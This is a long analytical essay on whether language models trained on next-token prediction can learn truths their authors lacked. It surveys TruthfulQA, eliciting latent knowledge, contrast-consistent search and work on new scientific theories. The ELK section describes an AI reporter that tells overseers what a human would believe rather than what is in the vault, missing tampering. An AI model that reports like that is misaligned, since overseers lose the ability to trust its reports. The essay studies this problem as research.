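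The critic also denied that an objective reveals much about what a learner will do. Some people try to predict winning lottery numbers, and we learn very little about them from the fact that the task is impossible. Similarly, a model with limited capacity would probably not use much of it to predict a person's random errors. The simplest way to predict systematic errors may be to reproduce the process that led to them, which would make the predictor rather like an imitator.

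Yudkowsky replied that the general comparison was false and that he hadn't meant to make it. He had been answering people who think that training on human text can't make a model smarter than the text. He also endorsed a reading on which his point holds for practically all tasks, including chess and calculating the digits of pi, because a system trained on them won't necessarily stop at human competence. In the earlier discussion he had said that any limits on a system's intelligence come from the trainer, not the loss. This is a significant qualification because the training procedure determines whether a real model discovers anything.

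Another commenter invented a game to show how little the difficulty of a task may matter. It is rock, paper, scissors, except that players see their opponent's move in advance in encrypted form. Perfect play would require breaking the encryption, but a program that ignores the encrypted message and plays at random still wins a third of the time, so we can't judge how clever the program is from the difficulty of perfect play. Similarly, a language model can have a low average loss while making no progress on the lines that would require it to surpass the people who wrote them.

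The same commenter asked whether a model does its most useful thinking *in order to* predict what a person would say, or *by* predicting what a person would say. A model could forecast the end of a news story directly, using patterns from many stories. It could also predict the words of a person reasoning about the story step by step, and reach a good answer because people's reasoning steps are good. The model might still reach a new conclusion this second way, but because it relied on human methods, this would be weaker evidence that next-token prediction had taught it something beyond what the people who wrote its training text understood.

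*Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* gives a reason to expect a model to learn at least some methods that don't come from human writing. It distinguishes the task that shapes a system from what the system then does, and compares a model to a child who learns addition partly because only addition reliably predicts the teacher's next word. Its main example is Anthropic's research on how its model Claude predicts where a line of text will break. The researchers found that Claude tracks its position in the line using spiral-shaped curves in a six-dimensional space and compares positions by rotating them, a method no author taught it. The example supports the claim that prediction can produce unfamiliar internal mechanisms, but where a line breaks is not an unknown fact about the world.

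The argument from prediction therefore shows that the authors' knowledge and ability don't limit, in principle, what next-token training can reward. It can't show that a real model will surpass the authors. Whether a model does so for a particular regularity depends on whether the texts contain enough evidence, whether training leads the model to use it, and whether the model can combine evidence scattered across many documents.

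## The case that the model learns what people would write, not what is true

In August 2025, AI researcher Beren Millidge argued against the view that a good enough predictor of text would end up knowing everything. He pointed out that next-token training fits a model to the text people have written. Even a model that had worked out the answer to an unsolved problem would be unlikely to give it, because the people whose writing it predicts don't know the answer.

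His example is alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. People who write "5 + 4 =" nearly always put 9 next, so a base model that predicts what they write also gets the sum right. People who write "The solution to alignment is" go on with a proposal of their own, or with a remark that nobody has found one. Some people had hoped that a base model would complete this prompt with the true solution, but a model that did so would be predicting the text badly.

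The log loss measures how heavily training discourages the truth in such places. Suppose the diarists in the port town often name a cause for their headaches, usually the sea air and never the lead pipes. A model that has identified the pipes could give them 90% of its probability and divide the other 10% among the diarists' explanations in proportion to how often each appears. Each of those explanations then gets a tenth of the probability that would match the diaries, which adds log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, to the loss each time a diarist names a cause. Training would push the model back to predicting the sea air, however good its evidence for the pipes.

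Millidge's general claim is that predicting text and learning what is true are aligned at first and later diverge. Early in training, a model improves at both by learning ordinary facts. Later, more of the remaining gains in prediction come from modelling who gets things wrong and how. He compares this to children who learn that English past tenses end in "-ed", say "goed" for a while, and then learn the exception. At some middle stage, a model might similarly generalise beyond what the writers of its training text knew, then lose this ability as it matched their text more closely. This is a conjecture, and the comparison also gives a reason to doubt it, because a child who has learned to say "went" still has the rule and applies it to new verbs.

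### Prompts from the future

Changing the prompt may not help. Millidge argues that if a user gave the model the opening of a textbook from 2050 that explains how researchers solved the problem, the model would continue with whatever such an opening usually introduces on today's internet. The internet has no real textbooks from 2050, so the likely sources are discussions about prompting and eccentric forums, and one could add science fiction. A Bayesian reader who saw the date would shift probability towards those sources, and a better predictor would do so more reliably.

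The difficulty can also be measured by how much information the prompt must supply. If the model gives the correct solution a probability of one in a million, the prompt must provide about 20 bits of evidence for that solution to make it as likely as not. A few words are enough to make a model write like a hydrologist because the training data contain many texts by hydrologists. Nobody who has solved alignment wrote any of the training data, so the prompt might need to include much of the solution. The user could instead generate a million answers and pick the right one, but would need a way to recognise it.

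Tuning a model to follow instructions doesn't remove the problem, in Millidge's view. The model now predicts what a helpful question-answerer would write, and that character doesn't know the solution either. (Reinforcement learning can reward an answer for being right, but only where someone or something can judge it.)

The argument works best for questions that people openly say they can't answer. It is weaker where the model can continue a past trend. In Yudkowsky's proposed experiment with dated scientific papers, a model could learn how papers change from year to year, and would need to extrapolate only slightly to continue from a heading dated one year after the last. The argument also has little force where authors record what they see, as in the burial register, because what people are likely to write differs from what is true mainly in passages where they state their beliefs.

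### Imitative falsehoods

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) measured how often models repeat people's errors. It defined an *imitative falsehood* as a false answer that has a high probability under the training data. For example, GPT-3 answered that someone who smashes a mirror will have seven years of bad luck. The model was reproducing its data well, so a better predictor might give such answers more often. GPT-3 also gave 14812 as the product of 1,241 and 123, which is 152,643, but that error came from learning too little from the data, and a better predictor would make fewer like it.

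The test has 817 questions that some people would answer falsely, on subjects such as health, law and conspiracy theories. The best model gave truthful answers to 58% of them, compared with 94% for a human participant who could use the internet. Larger models generally did worse. The largest GPT-Neo/J model was 17% less truthful than one a sixtieth of its size. Larger models did better on questions with the same form that didn't involve a misconception, which suggests that the phrasing of the questions didn't cause their lower scores on the test.

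Two features of the test made the trend look worse than it was. While writing 437 of the questions, Lin and colleagues discarded those that the largest GPT-3 consistently got right. They also counted "No comment" and true but irrelevant answers as truthful, which helped small models that said little of substance. Discarding those questions can't fully explain the trend, though, because other model families showed it too.

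In 2021, no model did significantly better than chance on a multiple-choice version of the test. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), Wen, Ankner and colleagues fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter base model of Llama 3.1 on correct labels, and it then classified proposed answers as true or false with 92.0% accuracy. Before fine-tuning, the model was often no better than chance, even with a carefully designed prompt. The 2,560 fine-tuning examples were too few to teach it much about health or law, so most of the relevant knowledge was probably already in the weights. Some of the gain may have come from learning how the test's false answers tend to be phrased.

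This result weakens the idea that a model trained on popular errors can learn only those errors. It doesn't show that a model can learn something absent from every text, because each TruthfulQA question has a published source that supports the true answer. The model had to separate what reliable authors wrote from what many other people wrote.

### Reporting the truth or reporting human belief

Millidge thinks that language models probably contain discoveries that nobody has extracted. He says prompts may fail to bring them out, but methods that examine a model's internal activity could succeed. Such a method must distinguish the model's representation of the truth from its representation of what people think.

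Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, explain why this is hard with an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond. One part of the system, the predictor, receives video from a camera in the vault and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show afterwards. Some actions would replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, yet the forecast video would look normal. To forecast it correctly, the predictor must somehow account for the tampering. The designers therefore add a second part, the reporter, which has access to the predictor's internal computation, and train it to answer questions about what is really in the vault.

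The reporter can be trained only on cases where people know the answer, and two different kinds of reporter would answer all of those cases correctly. A *direct translator* converts the predictor's representation of the situation, such as the coordinates of the diamond, into human terms such as "inside the vault". A *human simulator* predicts what a person would conclude from watching the video. The two give the same answers whenever people judge correctly, so they have the same training loss. They disagree when tampering would fool a person. Christiano and colleagues point out that nothing in the training favours the direct translator. If the people who supply the answers ever make mistakes, training favours the human simulator, because it reproduces those mistakes.

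The danger of getting a human simulator seems greater with a language model than with the predictor in the vault. That predictor forecasts video, so representing human beliefs may not help it much. A language model forecasts human writing, so a representation of what people believe is one of the most useful things it can learn. A human simulator would also be useless for discovery, because it would share any mistake that everyone makes.

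### How contrast-consistent search works

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to avoid human answers altogether. Their method, contrast-consistent search, compares the model's internal activity at the last token of the "Yes" and "No" versions of each question. Because the versions differ most obviously in their final word, the method subtracts the average activity for all the "Yes" versions from the activity for each one, and does the same for the "No" versions. Ideally, the main difference left is that one version is true and the other false.

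A linear probe then turns the activity into a probability, p⁺ for the "Yes" version and p⁻ for the "No" version. Training adjusts the probe, not the language model, to minimise the average over all questions of

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, so on its own it would allow a probe to always answer 0.5. With both terms, that probe has a loss of 0.25 on each question, while a probe that answers 0.9 and 0.1 has a loss of 0.01. The formula doesn't determine whether a high output means "true" or "false", so Burns and colleagues scored both readings and kept the more accurate one.

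On ten sets of questions, the probes reached an average accuracy of 71.2% across five models. The models' own answers, adjusted so that each option came up half the time, were 67.2% accurate, and probes trained on correct labels reached 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also tested the effect of putting a series of wrongly answered questions before each real one. The accuracy of UnifiedQA's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This suggests that the model had knowledge it didn't express, although the unfamiliar prompt, rather than the wrong answers, may have lowered its accuracy, because a series of correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the models.

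### What the search found instead

Farquhar and colleagues prove that any sorting of the questions can satisfy the search, and their proof uses a loophole in this formula. A probe that answered 1 and 0 for every question containing the word "banana", and 0 and 1 for every other question, would have a loss of zero.

Their experiments tested whether this happens with real probes. The "banana" and "shed" experiment used film reviews as prompts for Chinchilla, and the probes had to tell whether each review was positive. Contrast-consistent search and two simpler methods, one that looks for the direction of greatest variation and one that looks for clusters, all did well without the added words. When each prompt ended in one of the two words, chosen at random, the accuracy of all three fell to 50%, which is chance. The simpler methods now separated the prompts by their final word. The results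 of contrast-consistent search varied with its random starting point, but a substantial number of its 50 runs separated the words perfectly.

Real texts rarely end in "Banana", so the next experiment used an opinion. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert whom everyone copies and gave her a randomly chosen opinion that the review was positive or negative. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion but not the review's actual sentiment. An instruction-tuned model showed an equally clear effect only when the prompt repeated her opinion several times. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may have tracked whether the word in Alice's opinion matched the word in the answer, which is simpler than tracking a belief.

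A third experiment left Alice's opinion unstated. The task was to name the topic of a text, and earlier examples in the prompt showed her answering correctly except when the topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the contrast-consistent probes gave the wrong answer Alice would have given. The probes remained accurate on other topics. The simpler methods mostly gave the right topic, so this result is more mixed than the others. But it comes closest to the human simulator problem, because the probes recovered Alice's answer from the model's activity even though nothing in the new text stated it.

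Even innocuous changes in wording affected the probes' accuracy. On TruthfulQA, the probes for Chinchilla were more accurate when the prompt included an instruction to take each question literally. A probe that detected what the model represented as true should have been just as accurate without the instruction. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that extra consistency checks would help, because other people's beliefs can be as consistent as knowledge.

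### Later attempts without labels

One proposed repair, *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), sorts the pairs into clusters and removes each cluster's average separately, so that a distracting feature such as "Banana" has less influence. Wen and colleagues went further and changed the score that the search maximizes. Their method, internal coherence maximization, labels a whole set of statements and scores the labels mainly by how well the model can predict each one from all the others. It subtracts a penalty for contradictions, such as calling two different answers to the same sum correct. It starts with a few random labels, usually eight, then adds and revises labels one at a time, mostly keeping changes that raise the score.

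On TruthfulQA, a model fine-tuned on these labels reached 90.9% accuracy, compared with 92.0% from correct labels and 63.0% from contrast-consistent search. Labels that followed popular belief would also have been coherent, but these labels were much closer to the documented truth. This suggests that the truth, or at least informed opinion, is a prominent feature in this model.

Another experiment bears more directly on whether a model can learn regularities that its text doesn't state. The model was given two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and had to choose which was more likely to be the man's. It was right about 80% of the time without any human labels, as often as with correct ones. Five human annotators were right about 60% of the time. The model had evidently learned patterns of style that these people couldn't use and that no sentence in the posts needed to describe.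 But the patterns may not have been new to everyone, since a 2006 study of gender and blogging had used the same collection of posts.

Wen and colleagues also built a task on which their method should fail. It had to pick the better of two poems, where "better" secretly meant mentioning the sun, and it did no better than chance. The method finds concepts that are already prominent in the model. A regularity that no author has noticed might not be prominent, even if the model uses it for prediction. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for similar caution, proving that methods of this kind succeed when the pretrained model closely approximates the process that generates the data. If the model predicts people's shared errors in a certain context, a search for coherence could make those errors more consistent.

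In 2026, Canavan and colleagues tested a range of such methods, including a relative of internal coherence maximization that takes less compute, under harder conditions. When a character in the prompt agreed with a randomly chosen solution to a maths problem, most methods lost over 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. When the prompt asked whether political statements were factually correct, nearly all the methods produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning more closely than their factual accuracy. The methods were also about as confident on political value judgements, which have no agreed answer, as on maths. No method did reliably well, even with the cluster-based repair.

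The problem is milder for probes trained with correct labels. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found directions that separate true from false statements in most of its tasks, using models of 2 to 9 billion parameters. It warns that such probes may pick up features that merely correlate with truth, and reports one case involving whether a statement was affirmative or negative.

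### Keeping claims apart from facts

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a different kind of training in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals of its own. A team led by Bengio set out a formal version in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (June 2026). This version addresses Millidge's objection by giving claims and facts different forms in the training data.

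The data records an ordinary sentence from the web as a communication act, meaning that a certain source claimed X. It records verified measurements, proofs and the results of running programs as facts. For every claim, the system must include "X is true" among the latent variables that could explain why the source made it, along with any other explanations the system generates. One possible explanation of what the diarists wrote is that sea air causes headaches. Another is that the town's physician had told them so. A user could then ask for the probability that sea air causes headaches, instead of asking what a diarist would write. Under the theory's assumptions, the answer approaches the Bayesian posterior.

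This would remove the 3.3-bit penalty for naming the pipes, because the system's hypothesis about the cause would no longer have to be phrased in a diarist's words. It would not supply missing evidence, so if every text contained the same false claim and nothing else in the data bore on it, the posterior could favour the claim. Another risk, similar to the problem with the vault, arises because the training data include confirmed facts only where people or programs have been able to check them. On harder questions, a network could in principle treat "X is true" as "careful people would accept X" and still fit all its training data. The theory should state assumptions under which a shared factual cause wins out over imitation, but only experiments can settle whether a trained network meets them.

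The proposal is still at an early stage. Its central result is a mathematical argument that holds under stated conditions, according to *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a release from LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded in 2025. Later in July, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from Nvidia to train and evaluate core components at scale. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports that the two countries committed 300 million Canadian dollars in September to fund the next phase of the organisation's work.

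### A limit on speech more than on learning

Millidge's argument shows convincingly that a base model will often fail to state a truth that it represents, but it gives much less reason to think that the model won't learn the truth. Predicting whether a diary entry mentions a headache and predicting what its author blames are separate tasks, and the same network can do both. Even if every diarist who names a cause names the sea air, using the pattern in the houses with lead pipes still lowers the loss on health entries. Training therefore favors a model that uses the pattern to predict headaches but gives the sea air as the cause when it predicts a diarist's explanation.

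The objection holds when the truth makes no difference to the text. If the letters and sermons about a supposed saint's bone would read the same whoever's bone it was, training on them would teach a model only that people believed it was the saint's. Limited capacity can also lead a model to learn beliefs instead of facts. A common superstition appears in many texts, so learning its details may improve the model's predictions more than learning a real regularity that affects only a few.

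When nobody has stated a regularity, extracting it from the model is the harder problem. Wen and colleagues could confirm that their model identified bloggers' gender more accurately than the annotators did because the bloggers had stated it themselves. Without that record, the same method would still have produced a coherent set of labels, but no one could have told from the labels alone whether they reflected the truth, a common belief or some other prominent feature.

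## The case that a statistical learner cannot form new theories

Linking headaches to lead pipes takes no new concepts, because the people of the port town already had words for both. General relativity seems to require new concepts, since it treats gravity as the curvature of space and time, and no textbook of 1900 described it that way. Several critics argue that a statistical learner could find any number of regularities like the one about the pipes and still never arrive at a theory like Einstein's.

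### From experience to axioms

In a letter to Maurice Solovine, Einstein drew scientific discovery as a cycle. The scientist jumps from sense experience to a set of axioms, deduces what follows from them, and compares the results with experience. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, argues that large language models can deduce consequences from axioms but can't make the jump to the axioms.

He takes his terms from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. *Deduction* applies a rule to a case. If water from lead pipes causes headaches and a house has lead pipes, the people in it will tend to have headaches. *Induction* infers a rule from many cases and their results, as when someone compares hundreds of houses and finds that headaches are more common in those with lead pipes. *Abduction* starts from a surprising result and proposes something that would explain it. A doctor who knows about lead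 might guess that a patient with headaches has lead pipes. Someone who knew nothing about lead might propose, for the first time, that the pipes were poisoning people.

Both guesses count as abduction, but the doctor infers an unobserved fact from a known rule, which is ordinary Bayesian inference about a latent variable. The dispute is about whether a statistical learner can propose a rule that nobody had thought of.

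Zahavy, who works at Google DeepMind, thinks a current model could plausibly derive general relativity from the assumptions available to Einstein in 1915. It might even avoid a mistake that delayed Einstein by two years. In 1913, he and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann had nearly the right equations but rejected them because they wrongly concluded that the equations didn't reduce to Newton's law when gravity is weak.

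Zahavy thinks a model could not have supplied the assumptions themselves, especially the equivalence principle. Einstein imagined a physicist in a closed box accelerating through empty space. Dropped objects fall to the floor at the same rate, as they do on Earth, and Einstein concluded that acceleration and gravity are locally the same. Zahavy argues that Einstein relied on the bodily sensation of weight, which a model trained on text has never had.

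He suggests giving AI systems a world model, a network that simulates an environment in which a user or program can act. But such a network also learns from data, so this argument counts against learning from text alone, not against statistical learning. Even against learning from text alone, the argument isn't decisive, because the imagined box gave Einstein no new measurements, and physics books describe much of what he already knew about falling and acceleration.

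*LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (Balani and Panda, 2026) reports two replies that question whether a body is necessary. Farmer suggests that Einstein's step may have been to recognise that two separately developed ideas were the same, which a diagram can also reveal. Zheng-Xin points out that Richard Feynman later reached Einstein's equations from special relativity and quantum field theory, largely by deduction. Einstein could not have taken that route in 1915, because quantum field theory did not yet exist.

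### Whether the data were too scarce

Zahavy also argues that Einstein had too little data for induction. Newton's law was extremely accurate, and the one known anomaly was a slight drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on an undiscovered planet they called Vulcan. Any learner that changes its theory only to reduce its errors would therefore have had little reason to replace Newton's law. Much of the evidence for general relativity, such as the bending of starlight near the sun, came only after Einstein had published the theory.

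But a few observations can be strong evidence if they are improbable under the rival theories. Dalal and colleagues studied the choice between shifts and arbitrary matchings. In that setting, five pairs that fit a shift favour a shift over an arbitrary matching by 32,760 to 1.

The same reasoning applies to a measurement that Zahavy cites in Newton's favour. An object's inertial mass is its resistance to acceleration, and its gravitational mass determines how strongly gravity pulls on it. Experiments had shown that the two agree to about one part in a billion. If they were unrelated, and their ratio for a given material was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2, the chance of it falling within a billionth of 1 would be one in a billion. The measurement is therefore about 30 bits of evidence for any theory that requires the masses to be equal.

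A Newtonian could add a law that inertial and gravitational mass are equal, so these 30 bits don't favour general relativity over Newton's theory. They do make the equality a striking fact that needs explaining. Einstein said that his idea gave a deep physical meaning to the law that all bodies fall with the same acceleration. He had few anomalies to work with, but he was explaining existing data.

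Balani and Panda make a similar claim about Max Planck, who proposed in 1900 that matter exchanges energy with radiation only in units of E = hν, where ν is the frequency and h is a constant. They say Planck had no dataset to compress and was responding to the absurd consequence of classical physics that a hot body should radiate infinite energy. Yet they also accept that his formula for the radiation's spectrum already fitted the data. Planck had found that formula a few weeks earlier by matching it to new measurements, and he introduced the energy units to derive it. Their better point is that the formula fitted the data without any claim about units of energy, so the fit alone didn't require one.

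Balani and Panda also propose that a system can generate a new axiom only if its errors carry a physical penalty that grows with their size. A transformer with fixed weights doesn't meet this condition, because a wrong answer takes no more energy to compute than a right one. They cite tests by Gamal Eldin in which a 70-billion-parameter model solved all the problems that relied on established results but only 17% of those that required extrapolation, while the uncertainty in its output barely changed. The model's uncertainty was therefore a seriously poor guide to difficulty, but this doesn't show that new axioms depend on energy penalties, and Balani and Panda haven't tested their proposal. Their argument also applies only to models that have finished training. During training, errors do have consequences, because they raise the log loss and change the weights.

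### Theories that nobody has thought of

An older objection applies to every Bayesian learner, human or machine. Bayes' rule can't raise a prior of zero. A physicist in 1900 who divided all their probability among versions of Newton's theory could therefore never have reached general relativity by applying the rule, whatever they observed. Philosophers of science such as John Earman call this the *problem of new theories*.

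The physicist could reserve some probability, perhaps 5%, for "a theory that nobody has thought of yet". But Bayes' rule also requires the probability of the data under each hypothesis, and nobody can say how probable Mercury's drift is under an unspecified theory. Even after Einstein specifies his theory, the rule doesn't determine how much of the 5% it should get. Something other than Bayes' rule has to introduce the theory and give it a starting probability.

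Vishal Misra, who worked on the transformer experiments of Agarwal and colleagues, holds a similar view of language models. In *Language models* (2025), he predicts that a model trained on pre-1915 physics would never derive relativity, even with unlimited computing power. He argues that it could refine Newtonian approximations and connect existing results, but that rejecting absolute time "requires creating a new conceptual structure, not navigating within an existing one".

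Misra's cutoff is too late for his example, because Einstein had rejected absolute time in 1905 and a model with that cutoff could have read about it. With an earlier cutoff, it is less clear what counts as a new structure. Zahavy notes that physicists already had a formula for the time in a moving frame, but Poincaré and others regarded this time as fictitious. Einstein took it to be time itself. His step could be called a new conceptual structure or a new reading of an existing one, and Misra offers no test for deciding. The experiments can't settle Misra's prediction either, because they examined small networks on the kinds of problem those networks had trained on. Some researchers have begun to test it more directly by training a model only on text from before relativity.

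Karl Popper argued that theories start as conjectures and are not derived from data. Scientists then deduce predictions from a theory and try to refute them, and in his view no number of successful predictions makes the theory probable. The physicist David Deutsch, who has developed this view, holds that science seeks explanations and that a good explanation is hard to vary. The Greeks explained winter by the goddess Persephone's yearly stay in the underworld, but a story about different gods would have fitted the seasons just as well. The explanation based on the tilt of the earth's axis cannot be altered in this way, and it also implies that the southern hemisphere has winter while the north has summer.

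Deutsch thinks that a computer could in principle do whatever a brain does, including create theories, but that brains don't create explanations by extrapolating from data.

Machine learning is compatible with much of this. A network never works from data alone, because its design and random starting weights supply a first guess, which training corrects. This somewhat resembles conjecture and refutation, though the network makes only small corrections and doesn't choose what to observe next.

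Deutsch's emphasis on explanation is harder to answer. In *Shannon Got AI This Far. Kolmogorov Shows Where It Stops*, Misra (2026) recalls how physicists failed to detect the earth's motion through the aether, the medium that was supposed to carry light. Lorentz and FitzGerald kept the aether theory by proposing that moving objects contract by exactly enough to hide the motion. Lorentz's later version made the same predictions as special relativity. Log loss can't distinguish between theories that make identical predictions, so any preference for Einstein's must come from something else, such as its simplicity.

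### A prior for every computable theory

In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that gives every computable theory a nonzero probability. Each hypothesis is a computer program that gives probabilities for the data, and a program L bits long has a prior of 2^−L, so simpler theories start with an advantage. No theory is ever new to a learner with this prior, because every computable theory is already in its hypothesis space. General relativity would have been there from the beginning, with a very low probability that evidence could raise.

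The limit on a Bayesian learner's extra loss, log₂ (1 / P(h)), then equals L, the length of the program in bits. If the program for the best theory is 10,000 bits long, the learner loses at most 10,000 bits more than one that had used the theory from the start. In principle, this lets a Bayesian learner overcome the problem of new theories, at least for theories whose predictions a computer can calculate.

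One limitation is the amount of data. An extra 10,000 bits is negligible over a trillion tokens, but the evidence on a particular question may amount to only a few hundred bits. The length of a program also depends on the programming language. *Shannon vs Universal Compression* gives the standard result that changing the language adds at most a fixed constant to the loss, however long the data. With little data, that constant can determine which theory ranks higher. General relativity is fairly short in a language that includes the geometry of curved spaces, and much longer in one that doesn't. Mathematicians had developed this geometry before Einstein needed it, and a model trained on their work would have had the same advantage.

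The computational requirements are even harder to meet. A string's *Kolmogorov complexity* is the length of the shortest program that produces that string of symbols, and *Algorithmic Information Theory* gives a proof that no program can calculate it for every string. If such a program existed, another program, V, could use it to go through all strings in order and print the first whose complexity is greater than V's own length. But V would then be shorter than the shortest program that produces that string, which is a contradiction.

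Solomonoff's forecasts are also impossible to compute exactly. Even a search limited to programs of 300 bits would have to consider about 2 × 10⁹⁰ candidates, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A real learner can examine only a tiny fraction of them, so it needs some way to choose which ones.

### Discovery as compression

Jürgen Schmidhuber, an AI researcher, regards discovery as a form of compression. On this view, scientists look for a short program that accounts for their observations, and they make progress when they can describe those observations more simply. Next-token training closely fits this view. A model that gives a token the probability p can be used to store that token in about −log₂ p bits, so a lower log loss means a shorter record of the text. A theory is worth adopting if it shortens the record by more bits than it takes to write down.

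Zahavy objects that a system driven by compression might have preferred to patch Newton's theory with a planet like Vulcan. Suppose general relativity takes 2,000 more bits to write down than Newton's law, while adding a hidden planet to Newton's law takes only 100. Both account for the drift in Mercury's orbit, so the planet gives the shorter description by 1,900 bits, and Solomonoff's prior would also favour it. Later evidence would reverse this, because every failed search for the planet counts against it, and satellite clocks depart from Newton's theory in a way no hidden planet can explain.

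Planck's units of energy follow the same pattern. They added little to a formula that already fitted the data, but physicists later used the constant h to explain how light ejects electrons from metals, how atoms are built and how X-rays scatter. Compression therefore does more to explain why a good theory wins after the evidence has accumulated than why someone proposed it early.

A learner can investigate a theory without believing it, though. General relativity could have had a tiny posterior in 1915 and still have been worth testing, because it made a distinctive prediction about starlight during an eclipse. A model that only reads can work out which observation would decide between two theories, but it can't make that observation, so it can use the result only if someone has recorded it.

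Someone might answer that Einstein was compressing physics as a whole by bringing inertia and gravity into one framework. Zahavy replies that such simplicity is often visible only afterwards, and that Einstein worked through complicated equations he later abandoned. This is a good reason to doubt that a learner would find the theory through small steps that must each shorten the description, though compression could still be a standard for judging theories once they are found.

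### What a network can express and what it learns

A network isn't limited to theories that people have named. Twenty yes-or-no facts about a house can be combined in 1,048,576 ways, so there are 2^1,048,576 possible rules for giving a yes-or-no answer based on those facts. That number has more than 315,000 digits. A large enough network can represent any of these rules. In the experiments by Mingard and colleagues, a network's random starting weights acted as a prior over functions like these, whether or not anyone had described them.

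Language models also give every possible token a probability above zero, so no finite text is impossible. If a page on general relativity is 1,000 tokens long, and a model trained on text up to 1900 has an average loss of 3 bits per token on it, the model gives that page a probability of 2^−3,000. The model's hypothesis space doesn't exclude the theory, but in practice random sampling would never produce it.

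Misra bases a more specific objection to today's networks on the difference between Shannon entropy, which measures how unpredictable data are, and Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that generates them. The digits of pi look random, yet a short program based on the series 4 × (1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − 1/7 + …) generates them all. Misra argues that because deep learning minimises a loss derived from Shannon entropy, it "learns the outputs" but not the program behind them.

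This conclusion doesn't follow from the loss, because training rewards finding the program that generates the digits. A forecaster that treats the digits as random loses about 3.3 bits on each, while one that runs the program loses nothing. Networks sometimes find the underlying rule and sometimes don't. Those trained on planetary orbits can predict them well without learning the law of gravity. But Dalal and colleagues, who include Misra, cite research identifying the procedures that small networks had learned for the wrap-around arithmetic that shifts involve. In their own run, a transformer made no progress on shifts for 80,000 training steps and then suddenly began to recognise them.

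Another of their experiments supports Misra better. The transformer's average error on shifts rose from 0.12 to 1.28 bits when every sequence gave the numbers new symbols and stated their order at the start, and a network 112 times as large also failed. It succeeded when the unfamiliar symbols kept the same meanings throughout training. An ideal Bayesian learner would do equally well in all these cases. The network had apparently learned to do arithmetic with particular symbols, but had not learned a general idea of a shift that it could apply to new ones. New theories often apply an old structure to new things, so this weakness is relevant, though it may not extend to much larger models with broader training.

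Other critics believe that training holds models to the consensus. Wolf, in *The Einstein AI model*, compares current models to very obedient students and contrasts them with Copernicus, who proposed that the earth moves "despite all his training dataset". But the astronomical observations available to Copernicus didn't contradict a moving earth, even if most books did, and Aristarchus had proposed the idea some 1,800 years earlier. Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?*, argue that both next-token prediction and training on human feedback smooth away unusual ideas. This is more plausible for feedback than for next-token prediction. If one paper in a thousand takes a radical position, a model minimizes log loss by giving such positions a probability of one in a thousand, not by ignoring them.

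Shalyt and colleagues report that an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points by combining techniques from two fields of mathematics. Wolf's claim in early 2025 that language models had produced no new knowledge by connecting unrelated facts is therefore no longer true. Shalyt and colleagues see no fundamental limit on AI creativity, but they know of no AI that has successfully introduced a new physical principle or mathematical framework. They think novel ideas are easy to produce, but it is hard to judge which ones deserve years of work. Good physicists often make that judgement by instinct and rarely write down how, so a model trained on their papers has little to learn it from.

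## How inference from text differs from averaging opinions

Inference from text can use everything people wrote, whereas averaging their opinions uses only their opinions on the question at hand. Statisticians and philosophers have long studied this kind of averaging as part of *opinion pooling*, which combines several people's stated probabilities into one. People who worry that training holds a model to the consensus picture the model as averaging opinions in this way.

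### Ways of combining opinions

Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, compare the main methods of combining opinions. *Linear pooling* takes the average of people's probabilities, sometimes weighted. If one expert gives a claim a probability of 0.5 and another gives it 0.9, the equally weighted average is 0.7. *Logarithmic pooling*, which they call geometric, takes the geometric mean of the probabilities for each possibility and rescales the results to sum to one. For a yes-or-no claim, this means taking the geometric mean of the odds. The two experts' odds are 1 to 1 and 9 to 1, so the pooled odds are 3 to 1, a probability of 0.75. A *majority vote* returns the answer most people favour, regardless of how confident they are.

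Logarithmic pooling handles new evidence better than linear pooling because it gives the same result whether the evidence is applied before or after pooling. Suppose both experts learn of a result that is three times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. Their odds rise to 3 to 1 and 27 to 1, which pool to 9 to 1, and updating the earlier pool of 3 to 1 also gives 9 to 1. With linear pooling, averaging the updated probabilities gives 0.857, but updating the earlier average gives 0.875. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) notes that logarithmic pooling is *externally Bayesian*, meaning that the order makes no difference, and that linear pooling is not.

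Both methods preserve unanimity, so if every member of a panel says 0.9, the pooled probability is 0.9. Dietrich and List argue that this is right when all the members have the same evidence, but not when each has evidence of their own. Suppose three experts start at even odds and each reaches 0.9 through separate private evidence. Each piece of evidence favours the claim by 9 to 1, so together they favour it by 9 × 9 × 9, or 729 to 1. For private evidence, Dietrich and List recommend a third method, multiplicative pooling, which multiplies the experts' probabilities and corrects for their shared starting point.

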